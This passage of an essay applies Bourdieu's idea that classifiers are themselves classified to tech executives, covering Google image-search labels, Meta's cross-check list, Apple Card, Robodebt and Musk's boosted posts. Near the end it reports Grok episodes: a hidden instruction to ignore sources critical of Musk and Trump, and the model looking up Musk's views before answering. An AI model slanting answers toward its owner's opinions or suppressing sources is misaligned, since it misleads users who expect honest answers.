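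Apart from "gentleman", no label for the men appeared more than five times. Some were flattering, such as "talented" and "fun", and others concerned work, such as "business person" and "public speaking". The search labeled Bezos a "nerd" and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, a police officer. It labeled some executives holding a microphone "singing". The women's labels included "spokesperson", a comment on the hairstyle of Bozoma St. John, who had worked at Uber, and a sexual label for Marissa Mayer, who had run Yahoo.

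The labels for men were more varied almost entirely because men received a stock label less often. There were 90 stills of men and 90 of women. If each still received one label, about 27 of the men were labelled "gentleman", and the other 63 stills received 44 different labels. About 73 of the women were labelled "blond" or "girl", and the other 17 stills received 11 different labels. Among stills without a stock label, Google's system therefore used about as varied a set of labels for women as for men, roughly two for every three stills.

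### Known by name or by type

Google's image search could return an executive's name for one photograph and "gentleman" for another. Bezos was equally rich and powerful in both pictures. The results differed because Google had indexed only one of them, along with text that identified him.

This resembles an opposition in the conclusion of *Distinction*, where Bourdieu traces pairs of adjectives such as "unique" and "common" to a contrast between an elite and a mass of interchangeable people "existing only statistically". He was describing a way of seeing society that he thought produced endless complaints about levelling and decline. He did not himself believe that ordinary people lacked individuality. The contrast also recalls his point that members of a board of directors still count as individuals when they act together.

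Google's index had a similar effect without anyone needing to hold that view of society. The system could return a name only if other people had already published and captioned pictures of that person, but it could return a type using pictures of anyone who looked similar. Someone whom newspapers photograph every week will therefore usually get a name, while someone whose pictures sit in a family album will get a label such as "old lady on beach".

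But recognition in this sense depends on publicity, which is only loosely related to power. The first part of the audit returned the names of the actors Winona Ryder and Jackie Chan. A reclusive investor with far more money than either might well have been labelled "gentleman". Recognition is also not always an advantage. A protester may prefer the label "girl" if the alternative is that a stranger can use her face to find her name.

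A further experiment could separate the effect of status from the effect of having indexed photographs. Researchers could search with indexed photographs of little-known people, such as staff portraits from a school's website, and check how often Google returned the name in the caption. If it identified teachers as reliably as executives, the advantage would come from having a captioned photograph online. If it identified executives more often even when both had the same number of indexed photographs, something else about status would matter.

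Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya describe the stills as stripping the executives of their privilege. The executives did lose the advantage of being recognized by name, but the pictures still showed some signs of status. An unknown person rarely appears on a stage with a microphone, and labels such as "public speaking" and "event" probably came from the setting. Because the researchers took no stills of ordinary people in similar settings, the audit can't show whether Google treated the executives like everyone else once it failed to name them, or still treated them somewhat better.

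### How much can 180 stills show?

The recognition rates were 22% for men and 6% for women, or about 20 stills of men and 5 of women. The difference looks convincing if all 180 pictures are treated as independent of one another, since a gap this large would then arise by chance in only about one study in 800.

Ten stills of Tim Cook are not independent, however. They show the same face, and perhaps the same jacket and stage, so one label makes similar labels more likely. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of pictures by

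1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pictures per person and ρ measures how alike one person's labels are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, since the researchers don't report it. With ten stills per person, the divisor is 5.5, and 90 stills carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. A gap of 22% against 6% would then arise by chance in about one study in six.

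Fame is another possible explanation. Zuckerberg and Bezos appear in the news far more than Catz or Hood, so Google had more pictures to match them against. If that explains the gap, the inequality comes from how much attention newspapers and the public give each executive, and the search engine reproduced it.

The difference in stock labels also holds after the same correction. "Blond" and "girl" made up 81% of the women's labels and at most about 11% of the men's, since neither word could have appeared more than five times among the men's labels. Even with 16 independent stills on each side, chance would hardly ever produce such a gap. The choice of words matters more than the difference itself, which is expected from a system that mentions gender. The usual word for a man was a respectful term for an adult, while one of the two usual words for a woman who ran a company can also mean a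 child. In the first part of the audit, Google also applied "girl" to women of all ages.

The executives' pictures cannot show how few women and non-white people hold high positions in the industry, although Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya write that looking upward allowed them to show this. They selected the 18 people themselves and made half of them women. Company records or a random sample of executives could show who holds these positions.

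### From the labels to the owners

In the paper's short account of the 1987 lecture, people are always both classifiers and classified, and executives' own status determines how they classify. The second claim is stronger than Bourdieu's, since he treated the links between position and behaviour as only probable.

The test also differs from Bourdieu's argument, in which people are classified by their own acts of classification. When the schoolteacher calls a band vulgar, her judgement classifies her too. But Google labelled the executives in the stills by their appearance. A passer-by who looked like Pichai could have received the same label without ever having classified anyone.

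The first part of the audit is closer to the original idea, because it tries to infer something about the classifiers from the labels they produce. In a seminar announcement for the study, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya call the algorithm "a window for understanding the attitudes" of its designers, its owners and the data it learned from. For this they draw mainly on Bourdieu's work on education, which describes how children absorb a culture at home and at school and pass it on. They treat the algorithm as such a child and say it has a habitus, an idea close to Airoldi's machine habitus.

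If the labels reflect designers, owners and data all at once, it is hard to separate their influences. "Italian actors over 50" sounds like a search query. If Google's system learned its labels partly from searches and web pages, "girl" may reflect the public more than anyone at Google. The German labels also suggest that the system adapted to its expected users. Submitting the same faces from several countries would show how much the labels depend on the audience.

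Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya nevertheless hold that Bourdieu's theory "assigns direct responsibility to the algorithms' owners and designers". This reasoning is partly circular. They turned to the theory because Google's secrecy kept them from studying how its engineers built the system. They then used the theory to conclude that the engineers' and owners' culture had shaped the system. The labels are consistent with that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the engineers disliked the stereotypes and had never checked for them.

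Bourdieu's theory also doesn't settle who is to blame. If engineers' habitus works mostly without their noticing, as he thought, that helps explain how they could release a system that labels women executives "girl", but not whether they should have noticed the problem.

The paper's better argument for responsibility doesn't need Bourdieu. The researchers write that even if the labels reflect what users have searched for, designers should prevent them from harming people. The argument depends on a company's control over which labels it displays, which Google had already demonstrated by removing "gorilla". Once a company learns from an audit that its product calls women of all ages girls, it is responsible for what it does next, whatever its engineers think of women.

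That argument applies to only six of the 18 executives, those the paper lists under Google, its parent company Alphabet or its subsidiary YouTube: Pichai, Schmidt, Wojcicki, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the finance chief Ruth Porat. Bezos and Cook had no authority over Google's labels. Their companies also classify people, but the audit did not test their products. For the other 12 executives, it showed how Google's system classified the leaders of other companies.

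The researchers also applied the idea of studying up to themselves, stating that they are a Black woman and a white man and that their positions in society limit what they could see in the results. This is closer to Bourdieu's own practice than the stills are, although the researchers say little about how it changed their interpretation of any particular label.

### Later audits of image search

In 2022 Google made Google Lens its default tool for searching with a picture. The labels in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* therefore come from an earlier system, and an audit of Lens would be a new study.

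Most other audits of image search enter words and examine the faces that come back, instead of entering a face and reading the words. An early study by Kay and colleagues (2015) looked at searches for occupations and found that the pictures reinforced gender stereotypes and that whichever gender was in the minority in an occupation tended to look less professional. In 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues compared text with images on a large scale and concluded that images were especially likely to amplify gender bias.

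Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, review this work and add two audits of searches about politics. In August 2023 they sent queries through local internet addresses in 56 countries. Each query combined the name of a chamber of parliament with the word "person" in the country's main language, such as "senate person" for the United States. They chose "person" because words such as "politician" have a grammatical gender in many languages, which could affect the results. They took the first 75 pictures for each of 84 chambers and obtained 6,363 images showing 58,343 people.

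On average, women made up 29.2% of the people in Google's image results for lower or single chambers of parliament and 28.1% for upper chambers. These figures are far below women's half of the population but slightly above their average share of seats, so whether they count as bias depends on the comparison. A second audit, of 152,098 images from 11 countries, also concluded overall that Google's results on average reflected the real composition of parliaments and did not make them look more male.

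The audit of executives would have benefited from a similar pair of comparisons. Google recognised men more often than women, but readers can't tell whether that gap was larger or smaller than the gap in how often the press publishes their pictures. The label "girl" is easier to judge, because it describes a chief executive poorly by either standard.

Rohrbach and colleagues also relied on a machine, Amazon's Rekognition, to identify women. Its errors matter when the difference is only a few percentage points. Suppose that women made up 27% of the people in the pictures, and that the program classified all the women correctly but mistook 3% of the men for women. It would then report 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.03, or 29.2%. An error that small could make a search engine seem to overrepresent women slightly when its results matched reality. The Google audit found that such errors can also vary by race,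 which would distort comparisons between countries.

Neither kind of audit shows how the results affect people. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya, for example, did not test whether anyone who saw the label "girl" thought less of the woman in the picture. In *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people, and that researchers need to examine the organisations and politics around the algorithm.

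Rohrbach and colleagues did run such a test for political searches, in two online experiments with 1,388 people. Participants who saw results with especially few women or non-white politicians underestimated these groups' share of seats by roughly 10 percentage points. Those who gave lower estimates thought candidates from these groups had less chance of winning and felt their own voices counted for less. The search results shown in the experiments were more extreme than those found in the audits, so Google's actual results in 2023 probably had a weaker effect.

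## Whether technology decision-makers escape their own products' classifications

Google's system labelled 18 executives in the audit, but 12 of them ran other companies, so their labels don't show how executives fare under their own companies' products. A company's product may treat its executive like anyone else, or the company may have a special rule for people like him. He may also never be among the people the product sorts, or he may be able to change the result.

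One person can be in several of these situations. Mark Zuckerberg has a Facebook account, that account has had extra protection from the company's moderators, and he can have the moderation rules rewritten.

### The Apple co-founder's credit limit

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, which Apple offered with the bank Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. He added that it was hard to reach a human for a correction.

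The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published in March 2021, found no evidence that Goldman Sachs had unlawfully discriminated against women. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. The bank assessed each applicant separately, although the couples had assumed that sharing money meant they would get equal credit limits. A woman who had used her husband's card for years could have a weak credit record of her own. The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for explaining its decisions badly.

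Wozniak's fame didn't help his wife, which suggests that Goldman Sachs's model ignored it. But his case is a weak test, because he hadn't helped run Apple for decades, Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions, and he was the one with the high limit. The case of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, is a better test. According to the news site The Information, Goldman Sachs's system rejected Cook's application while the companies were testing the Apple Card, because impostors often use famous people's names. The bank then made an exception for him.

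After Hansson's complaint spread, customer service made an exception for his wife too, raising her limit to match his. Few people would have heard the shop owner who missed his loan by three points, even if he had complained just as loudly. So status can affect what happens after a score is assigned, even when it doesn't change the score.

### A second look for people who know someone

Facebook's software and moderators remove posts that break its rules. Since 2013, a system now called cross-check has given some accounts extra review before their posts are removed. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed it in September 2021, using documents from the former employee Frances Haugen. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential internal review from 2019 that the newspaper had found: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." *Meta had a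 double standard for moderating high-profile users* (Bove, 2022) reports that the system covered Zuckerberg himself, as well as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Donald Trump.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, asked its Oversight Board for advice on its cross-check program. Meta funds the Board, which otherwise works largely independently. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes the program in detail, although Meta answered only 58 of the Board's 74 questions in full.

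Meta told the Board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. Even if 99% of those attempts were correct, a million would be mistakes. An ordinary user's post usually came down once software or a moderator had flagged it. A post from a listed account stayed up while a regional team that knew the local language reviewed it. If that team also thought it broke the rules, the post still stayed up and went to the Early Response Team, which could make exceptions that ordinary moderators could not, such as for newsworthy posts. Difficult cases went on to lawyers, policy staff and press officers, and a few went to the company's top leadership.

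A post could go through five reviews, counting the first flag. If any later reviewer found it acceptable, the process ended and the post stayed up.

Under such a rule, each extra review gives a post another chance to be cleared. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of rule-breaking posts, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. An ordinary user's flagged post comes down, but a listed user's rule-breaking post has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of surviving two further reviews and a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of surviving four.

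The rule also protects harmless posts. If each reviewer recognises 80% of the posts that the software flagged by mistake, two reviews save 96% of them (1 − 0.2²). Ordinary users lose all of their wrongly flagged posts unless an appeal succeeds.

Listed users also gained from the delay. A decision took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and 222 days in one case. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so a removal after 12 days achieves little. In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. They stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and drew 56 million views.

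Meta's six categories of listed accounts included governments, media organisations, advertisers and accounts that it had often punished by mistake. It also considered how senior an executive would have to step in if moderators made a mistake. The Board concluded that a key purpose of the list was to avoid "provoking people who have the means to engage senior-level executives directly". Such access to executives is close to what Bourdieu meant by social capital. A shop owner and a celebrity may post the same picture, but the celebrity probably knows someone at Meta. The last possible reviewers of Zuckerberg's own posts are leaders who report to him.

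I think the problem was who got a second review, not the review itself. Reviewers of listed accounts overturned between 30% and 90% of the original decisions, depending on the period. Meta also built a system that picks posts from any user for a second review, partly by how likely a mistake seems, and there reviewers overturned 70% to 80%. But Meta put listed accounts first and guaranteed a second review mainly to people who mattered to its business. When reviewers ran out of time, ordinary users' posts came down after two to four days without one, and many of those removals must have been wrong.

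The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta published a reply to each.

| Meta's reply | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Implement fully | 11 | Clear the backlog; act at once on the most harmful posts |
| Implement in part | 15 | Separate human-rights cases from business ones; publish criteria for the list |
| No further action | 5 | Let users apply to join; mark certain listed accounts publicly |
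| Assess feasibility | 1 | Tell account holders that they are on the list and let them decline |

Four of the five proposals Meta refused would have revealed who was on the list or how many people saw harmful posts because of it. Meta argued that marking accounts would make them targets and encourage people to abuse the system. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, people can now ask to be left off the list, but the company won't confirm whether they were ever on it. A listed user may therefore be unaware of her advantage, just as the caretaker is unaware of the cheap loan he was never shown.

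The cross-check list remained in use after the criticism. According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the teams behind cross-check asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend it to more users. One result was more money for a separate system that sends some cases to several reviewers and takes a majority vote.

In September 2026 a court in New Mexico watched a recorded deposition in which the state's lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about Meta's cross-check list. The list grew from 13,500 American people, groups and pages in November 2020 to more than 799,000 in August 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025*. Zuckerberg said he had not seen the list and that the rules were the same for everyone. He couldn't say whether Meta had followed the Board's advice.

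I doubt that the list grew 59-fold. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and Meta put the number at about 660,000 for October 2021. The 13,500 must be a count of something narrower. The later figure still shows that a very large protected category existed four years after the scandal.

Ordinary users had less success escaping classification. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that AI often handled the appeals too. A month earlier, the Oversight Board had said that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

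### People who never enter the data

To get special treatment from Facebook, a person needs an account. Other systems hold no data at all on the people who commission them.

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a student lives on benefits for 13 fortnights, then finds a job and earns 2,000 dollars in each of the other 13. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she spent on benefits, when she had earned nothing. It would then send her a bill and leave her to prove that it was wrong.

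A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Australia's Robodebt scheme was neither fair nor legal, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay its victims a further 475 million Australian dollars. The scheme's income averaging would also misstate the income of a minister who lost office halfway through the year. But he would have no benefits to repay, so the error would cost him nothing, even without an exemption for ministers.

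In 2019 Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Amazon's software tracked how fast warehouse workers handled packages and how long they paused, and could issue warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. The company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, did not handle packages, so the software did not measure his work. Since 2022 a Californian law has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas.

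An executive appears in the data behind bail scores only if the police arrest him. If a judge then sets bail, he can usually pay it.

This is probably the most common of the four situations, and it is easy to overlook because no document records it. Bezos is missing from the warehouse data for much the same reason that farmers were missing from Bourdieu's survey, but he loses nothing by it. Decision-makers' absence from the data may also delay the correction of errors. For example, a minister who had once received a Robodebt bill might have asked about its income averaging sooner.

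### Posts multiplied by a thousand

In February 2023 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, asked his engineers why fewer people were seeing his posts. One of them showed him internal data and a chart of Google searches, which suggested that the public had become less interested in him. Musk fired the engineer, according to Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer.

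A few days later, President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got far more views than Musk's. Schiffer and Newton reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023) that about 80 engineers then worked on the problem, and that the company began multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000.

A feed like Twitter's ranks posts mainly by how likely each user is to respond to them. Suppose a video about sports cars scores 0.70 for the shop owner and a post by Musk scores 0.002, because the shop owner has never shown interest in him. With the multiplier, Musk's post scores 2 and goes to the top. The company can override its prediction about the shop owner without changing it.

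Musk called the report bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. Schiffer and Newton relied on anonymous staff, who also said the company had since lowered the multiplier. At the end of March, Twitter published part of its recommendation code. Readers noticed that it labelled authors as Democrats, Republicans, "power users" or Elon Musk. The company said it used these labels only for statistics, and it deleted them. Even if so, the separate label for Musk suggests that staff felt they had to watch his numbers. The published code is not enough to tell whether the company, now called X, still boosts Musk, because it may not include every setting in use.

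Graham and Andrejevic (2024), in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, looked from outside the company for signs that X was boosting Musk's posts. They compared his figures with those of other prominent accounts and found a sudden change around 13 July 2024, after which views of his posts were 138% higher and reposts 238% higher. But on that day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump, so many people had their own reasons to read Musk's posts. A better test would use new accounts that differed only in whether they followed Musk, and count how often X showed his posts to each.

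Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which produced three further episodes in 2025.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that a new employee had added the instruction without approval and that Musk had not been involved. The company removed the instruction.

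In July people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up Musk's posts on the subject. xAI explained that the model identified xAI as its maker and searched for the company's or Musk's views to align its answer with them. The company then changed Grok's instructions.

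In November Grok ranked Musk among the greatest minds in history and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting".

xAI and Musk blamed an employee, the model and the users in turn. The July explanation interests me most, because if it is correct nobody had to give an order. The annotators in Buenos Aires also tried to guess what the client would value, but they depended on the client for their wages, and Grok had nothing to gain. In May 2025 xAI began to publish Grok's standing instructions, so outsiders could now catch another instruction like February's. They would learn much less about what the model picked up in training, which may explain the other two episodes.

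### Engineers are scored too

*The Society of Algorithms*, by Burrell and Fourcade, argues that a new occupational class called the coding elite has gained power through its technical control of digital production and through the labour of a "cybertariat". The coding elite are those who "hold and control the data and software". Members of the cybertariat, such as the annotators in Sofia, produce and refine the data that train the algorithms, sometimes until they have automated their own jobs.

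The people who handle data often don't control them. The engineer Musk fired could retrieve and interpret the data on Musk's popularity, but he didn't own them and couldn't make his employer accept them. *How is digitization changing work?*, an essay by a colleague of Burrell and Fourcade, argues that researchers are too quick to conclude that "coders rule us", and the firing supports that argument.

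Employers also rank engineers. In 2021 the software company Xsolla dismissed about 150 people after its data team analysed their activity in emails, chats and documents and tagged them as unengaged. Early in 2025 Meta cut about 5% of its staff as low performers. Later that year, Business Insider reported that Meta had told employees their reviews would assess "AI-driven impact" from 2026. An engineer at Meta can therefore build a system that classifies other people's posts while a manager grades how much the engineer achieves with AI.

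Such an engineer is far better off than a warehouse worker, with higher pay and an easier time finding another job. Still, I would divide the coding elite into owners, who have economic capital and the authority that comes with it, and engineers, who mostly have technical knowledge, a form of cultural capital that they sell to owners.

### Judges whom executives don't employ

Other people classify executives, whatever the executives' own products do. In September 2026, jurors in New Mexico found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about matters such as privacy and hate speech, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Hendricks (2026) reports in *No corporation is too powerful* that many of these statements came from Zuckerberg and from Sheryl Sandberg, the company's former chief operating officer.

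In October a judge ordered Meta to pay 25 billion dollars. Rijo notes that the longest passage of the judgment is about the company's cross-check list. Zuckerberg had strenuously denied in testimony that the list undercut Meta's public promises, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*.

Jurors rejected some of New Mexico's claims about the removal of harmful content, and Meta says it will win on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The state's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years.

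Meta's shares rose by 2% after the judge fined it 25 billion dollars. The company was worth about 1.8 trillion dollars, so its shareholders gained roughly 36 billion on paper that day. Investors may have feared the 35 to 40 billion that the state had asked for, or they may have been looking ahead to the quarterly results due later that day. *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that the shares had fallen by only half a percent in August, when a New Mexico judge compared Meta to a polluting factory in a ruling that cost it over half a billion dollars.

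In Bourdieu's terms, the court and the stock market are different fields. The judge wanted to know whether Meta had told the truth, and investors wanted to know what it would earn. Neither can easily remove Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the company's votes.

Newspapers and magazines rank powerful people too. In *Homo academicus*, Bourdieu critically analyzed a 1981 poll in which the magazine *Lire* named France's most influential intellectuals. The editors chose the voters, many of them journalists who also wrote books, and so largely decided what counted as influence. Readers of a list of the most important people in AI could likewise ask who chose the judges.

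Governments can classify a whole company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

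So the power to change what a product does, which worked in Musk's favour at Twitter, here became the reason for an unwelcome label.

The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

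This is a classification struggle in Bourdieu's sense, and one side is the state, which has special power to make names official. But the Pentagon has declared Anthropic a risk as a firm, not its chief executive, Dario Amodei, or any of its engineers. The designation may well affect these people's positions, through their reputations and the value of their shares, but it is not a judgement of each person.

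### What Bourdieu's claim requires

The claim in Bourdieu's 1987 lecture is true of Zuckerberg only if he holds a position in social space and other people judge him. It doesn't require Facebook's moderators to treat him like everyone else, or to moderate him at all. Bezos's absence from the warehouse data therefore doesn't count against the claim, and a "gentleman" label from Google's image search gives it little support.

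Whether executives are subject to their own products is a question about fairness and accountability. A company may be wrong to exempt its leaders from its rules even if everyone has an opinion of them. If Amazon had timed Bezos at a packing table for a week, the warehouse workers would have gained no power over him.

I think Bourdieu's claim that classifiers are also classified is, on its own, too easy to satisfy. Somebody has an opinion of nearly everyone, so no executive could count as a counterexample. It is more informative to compare what different people can do about a judgement. Anthropic knew its label, learned the government's reasons and could take the matter to two courts. The shop owner had no such means of contesting his 577 points. The users whom Meta's AI banned by mistake could often appeal only to AI.

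The New Mexico case comes closest to Bourdieu's line that taste "classifies the classifier". Meta's cross-check program divided users into those who were guaranteed a second review and those who were not, while the company told the public that the same rules applied to everyone. Outsiders who learned of this drew conclusions about the people responsible, much as the shop owner drew conclusions about the teacher who called his band vulgar. The shop owner heard the remark in person, whereas outsiders relied on documents that Haugen had copied.
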